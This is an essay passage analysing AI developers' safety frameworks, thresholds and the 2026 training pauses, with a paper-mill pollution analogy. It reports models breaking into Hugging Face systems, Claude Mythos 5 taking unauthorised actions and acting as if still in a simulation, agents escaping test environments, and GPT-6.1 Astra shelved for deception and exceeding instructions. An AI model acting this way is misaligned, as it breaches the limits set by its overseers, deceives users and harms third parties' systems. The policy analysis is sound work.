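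Anthropic (2026) has since described the difficulty of judging this risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but those tests don't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. Because of this uncertainty, the company added the safeguards, including classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers.

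Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards early, as defenders would predict, when it could have called the evidence inconclusive and released the model under the old ones. But the safeguards met a lower standard than the one Anthropic had promised at the start of the month. Version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, no longer required ASL-3 security against some insiders with access to the systems that handle the model's weights.

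### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic had to make a similar judgement in February 2026 about Claude Opus 4.6. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to do the work of one of its entry-level researchers. The model scored so well on most of the automated tests that Anthropic could no longer use them to rule this out. According to the model's system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, who were asked whether three months of work on tools and supporting software would probably turn the model into a drop-in replacement for such a researcher.

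Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted these last five. Some had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, and others became more pessimistic on reflection. The company reported the result as 0 out of 16 and concluded that the model was below the threshold.

The five who said yes may well have been mistaken. Some of them had also said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. If people misread such a question one time in five, about three of the 16 would say yes even if none of them believed it, and there would be a 20% chance of five or more. But if four of the staff really thought the model was ready, about one of them would have said no by mistake at the same error rate. The system card describes no similar check on the 11 who said no, and checking only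 the yes answers can lower the count but not raise it.

Anthropic chose caution when it was in doubt about weapons, but carried on when it was in doubt about AI research. The burden of the safeguards may partly explain the difference. Anthropic says it could put ASL-3 in place with a reasonable burden on its operations, but that one company might be unable to provide the safeguards for higher levels. Two cases are too few, though, to show that Anthropic is cautious only when the burden is manageable.

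### Limits that move

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. GovAI describes the original commitment as a promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer quotes slightly weaker wording, in which the policy "implicitly" required a temporary pause in training. The new version has no such promise. An executive told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

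Anthropic also cited the ambiguity of thresholds, which was greater than it had expected and weakened its case for persuading other companies and governments to act. Its other reasons were that the US government had shown little interest in AI safety rules, and that the highest security standard in a report by the research organisation RAND was, in RAND's words, "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

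That candour counts in Anthropic's favour, because a company that only wanted to look compliant would have chosen the loose definitions. Yet a promise to pause is only useful when safeguards aren't ready, and Anthropic withdrew its promise when it foresaw that they wouldn't be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) warns that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, but concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen".

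Anthropic's old policy required it to reduce each model's risk to an acceptable level, whatever its rivals did. Now it publishes Risk Reports with its reasoning on whether a model's benefits to the world justify the risks. Anthropic estimates both, and under this approach a model with ten times the benefit could justify ten times the risk.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research also looks very different, and is much higher than matching an entry-level researcher. By July 2026, a model reached it only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automated research. If the effective scale of AI training, counting both extra computing power and better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed would fit two years of growth into one, or about 81-fold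 growth.

The comparison isn't exact. The old policy already had a second, higher threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, and the new one has a separate entry for moderately autonomous models that could sabotage important work. Anthropic plans to describe the risk from those models in its reports. But the AI research threshold now also defines which models count as "highly capable" in the policy's rules on external review. Raising the threshold therefore delays when outsiders must check the company's reasoning, although Anthropic has been running pilot reviews.

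OpenAI loosened its framework in another way in April 2025, when it added a clause allowing it to adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to make sure that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework covers. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who said the company was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

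Anthropic's current policy also depends on what competitors do. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless a rival's are weak, whereas Anthropic promises to follow its own recommendations for the industry only when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. When nobody knows what a rival is doing, OpenAI is therefore still held to its stricter standard, while Anthropic is held only to its looser one. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about rivals in either of its posts about Astra, the model it delayed in the summer of 2026.

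David Manheim, an AI policy researcher, harshly criticizes such changes. He thinks that when a dangerous capability appears, people argue about definitions after the model is already on sale, whereas those who drew the red lines assumed that everyone would notice and something would change. He compares this to a town that keeps lowering the sign marking the minimum safe level of its reservoir. He isn't against red lines that governments enforce, but thinks each line that companies ignore makes people take the next one less seriously.

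Manheim's criticism fits the threshold for AI research well but the one for biological weapons less well, because Anthropic did add safeguards when its models came close to the latter. It also kept developing, as its policy allowed. Manheim would probably answer that the public thought a red line meant stopping.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

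Almost no framework set a numerical limit on risk or a capability threshold at which development would pause. This matters for the permission objection because a company can't work up to a threshold it hasn't set. The grades also cover only the written policies, so a company could score well and ignore its own policy, or score badly and be careful in practice.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index also covers conduct. Outside experts grade companies on indicators in six areas, including the quality of their safety frameworks. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the best overall grade, C+, and no company got more than a D for its preparations against existential risk. Both sets of grades predate Anthropic's new policy and the events of summer 2026.

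### The pauses of 2026

During an internal test in July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next three months, OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted their work more than one would expect if the permission objection were right. The table also includes Anthropic's two earlier decisions.

| Date | Decision | Main reason given | Did a published threshold drive it? |
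|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic adds ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 | It might help people make weapons | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic keeps Claude Opus 4.6 below its AI research threshold | Staff survey | Yes, but Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached it |
| Summer 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in | Mostly no |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic pauses some training for several weeks | Models took unauthorised actions | No |
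| August 2026 | OpenAI holds back work on Astra | Possible "Critical" ability in cyberattacks | Yes |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI pauses training and testing of its most capable models | A model gained limited internet access | No |
| September 2026 | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and exceeding its instructions | OpenAI named none |

Astra is the clearest case of a threshold that worked. OpenAI's framework rates a model's cyber ability as Critical if the model can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached this level, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI acted before it was sure Astra had reached the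 threshold, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.

The break-in, rather than Astra's possible rating, led to the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions both, but OpenAI's later post, *Path to Astra* (2026), explains that the company paused after the break-in to secure its training systems. It held back its largest training run until 28 August.

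On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was over the Critical threshold and, in the same post, judged its safeguards good enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where users tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task, Sol tried in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

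OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests, designed the safeguards and approved them, all within 25 days of its first warning. But the threshold did cause real delays, and only a small group initially had access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. The framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model only until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the threshold was never a permanent barrier.

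OpenAI also spends money on safety below its threshold. Sol is below the Critical level for cyberattacks, but since the break-in OpenAI has required close monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools during reinforcement learning or testing. The company estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. A developer that saw its threshold as permission would have had little reason to pay for this monitoring.

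The best evidence against the permission objection is OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, shortly before its planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). It was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. OpenAI's published thresholds are for dangerous capabilities, such as cyberattack skills, and Jain cited none of them. A model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so OpenAI might have shelved it for commercial reasons even if it posed no wider danger.

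OpenAI does have standards besides its thresholds. For GPT-6 Astra, it introduced an alignment test that could block even internal use. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a model must now pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. These reviews are close to the continuing duty that defenders say applies below a threshold, but OpenAI can change them as easily as its thresholds.

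*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped some training for several weeks after two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government test, and continued to act as if it were in a simulation after finding evidence that it was on the live internet. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause five months earlier, so defenders of its policy can't credit the policy with the pause, although critics also can't say that the company does only what the policy requires.

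All three training pauses came after models had already broken into a company's systems or reached the internet, whereas the thresholds mostly concern what a model is able to do. Waiting for a failure is an acceptable way to learn if the first one is small, but it would be too late if a model had helped someone release a virus. Adler, who now works on AI standards, told Fortune that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down".

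### What the companies' accounts leave out

Most of this record comes from the companies, and their accounts don't always match press reports from the time. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported on 26 September that OpenAI decided to pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. In November OpenAI said the pause had begun on 20 September, five days before that disclosure, because a research model had exploited a configuration error. The company may have announced the pause late, or reporters may have linked two separate events, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

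Anthropic's pause was also hard for outsiders to see. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed its own pause.

Companies have good reason to publicise caution. Nolan notes that both companies were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public and seemed to be competing to look more attentive to safety. If a company made 20 borderline decisions in a year, settled 15 in its own favour and announced only the other five, the public would see a perfect record. EconoTimes also reports that California's lawsuit against OpenAI concerns at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped test environments. Most of these incidents led to no announced pause.

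There is also no comparison group, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in 2026 without a framework. The break-in would still have embarrassed it, and more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way of slowing development if necessary. Either alone might have led to a pause. Comparing companies with and without thresholds wouldn't reliably show what effect the thresholds had, because the companies that adopted them early were probably already more worried about safety.

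### Paper mills below their permits

Pollution research has better data, because hundreds of plants regularly report their discharges under legal limits. Economists have found that American pulp and paper mills typically discharge far less than their permits allow, often around half. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies naturally work up to a limit.

In *Enforcement and over-compliance* (2008), Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward examined why mills discharge less pollution than their permits allow. When regulators fined a mill, many mills already well within their permits cut their discharges further, even if the fine was for another mill. Mills that had been over the limit often cut their pollution by much more than the law required.

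A mill might leave a margin without caring about the river at all. Its discharges vary from month to month, so it has to aim below the limit to avoid exceeding it by accident. If the discharges follow a bell curve with standard deviation c times their average m, a mill that wants to stay within the limit L except in a small share of months must choose

m = L / (1 + z × c),

where z is larger the fewer breaches the mill will accept. With c at 0.3, a mill that accepts a breach in one month out of 100 (z ≈ 2.33) will aim for 59% of the limit. If heavier fines persuade it to accept only one in 1,000 (z ≈ 3.09), it will aim for 52%. This is one way that a fine could make a mill cleaner even though it was already obeying the law. Equipment matters too, since the machinery that removes one pollutant often removes others.

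AI developers have a similar reason to leave a margin, since they can't measure risk precisely, and Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 looks like such a margin. But an inspector can average a mill's varying readings over a year, whereas an error in a company's estimate of catastrophic risk may go unnoticed until the catastrophe. A mill making the same paper can also stay at half its limit for decades, while each new AI model is usually more capable than the last and needs stronger safeguards to keep the same margin.

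The largest difference between the mills and AI developers is enforcement. The mills in the study faced a regulator that fined violators, and they cut pollution when it did. For most of the period since 2023, AI developers faced no fines for crossing their own thresholds, and the legal powers over them are still new. The evidence from paper mills suggests that companies will stay well below a limit if somebody else enforces it. It is much weaker evidence about limits that a company can rewrite, because a mill whose discharges approach its permitted level has to ask the regulator for a looser permit.
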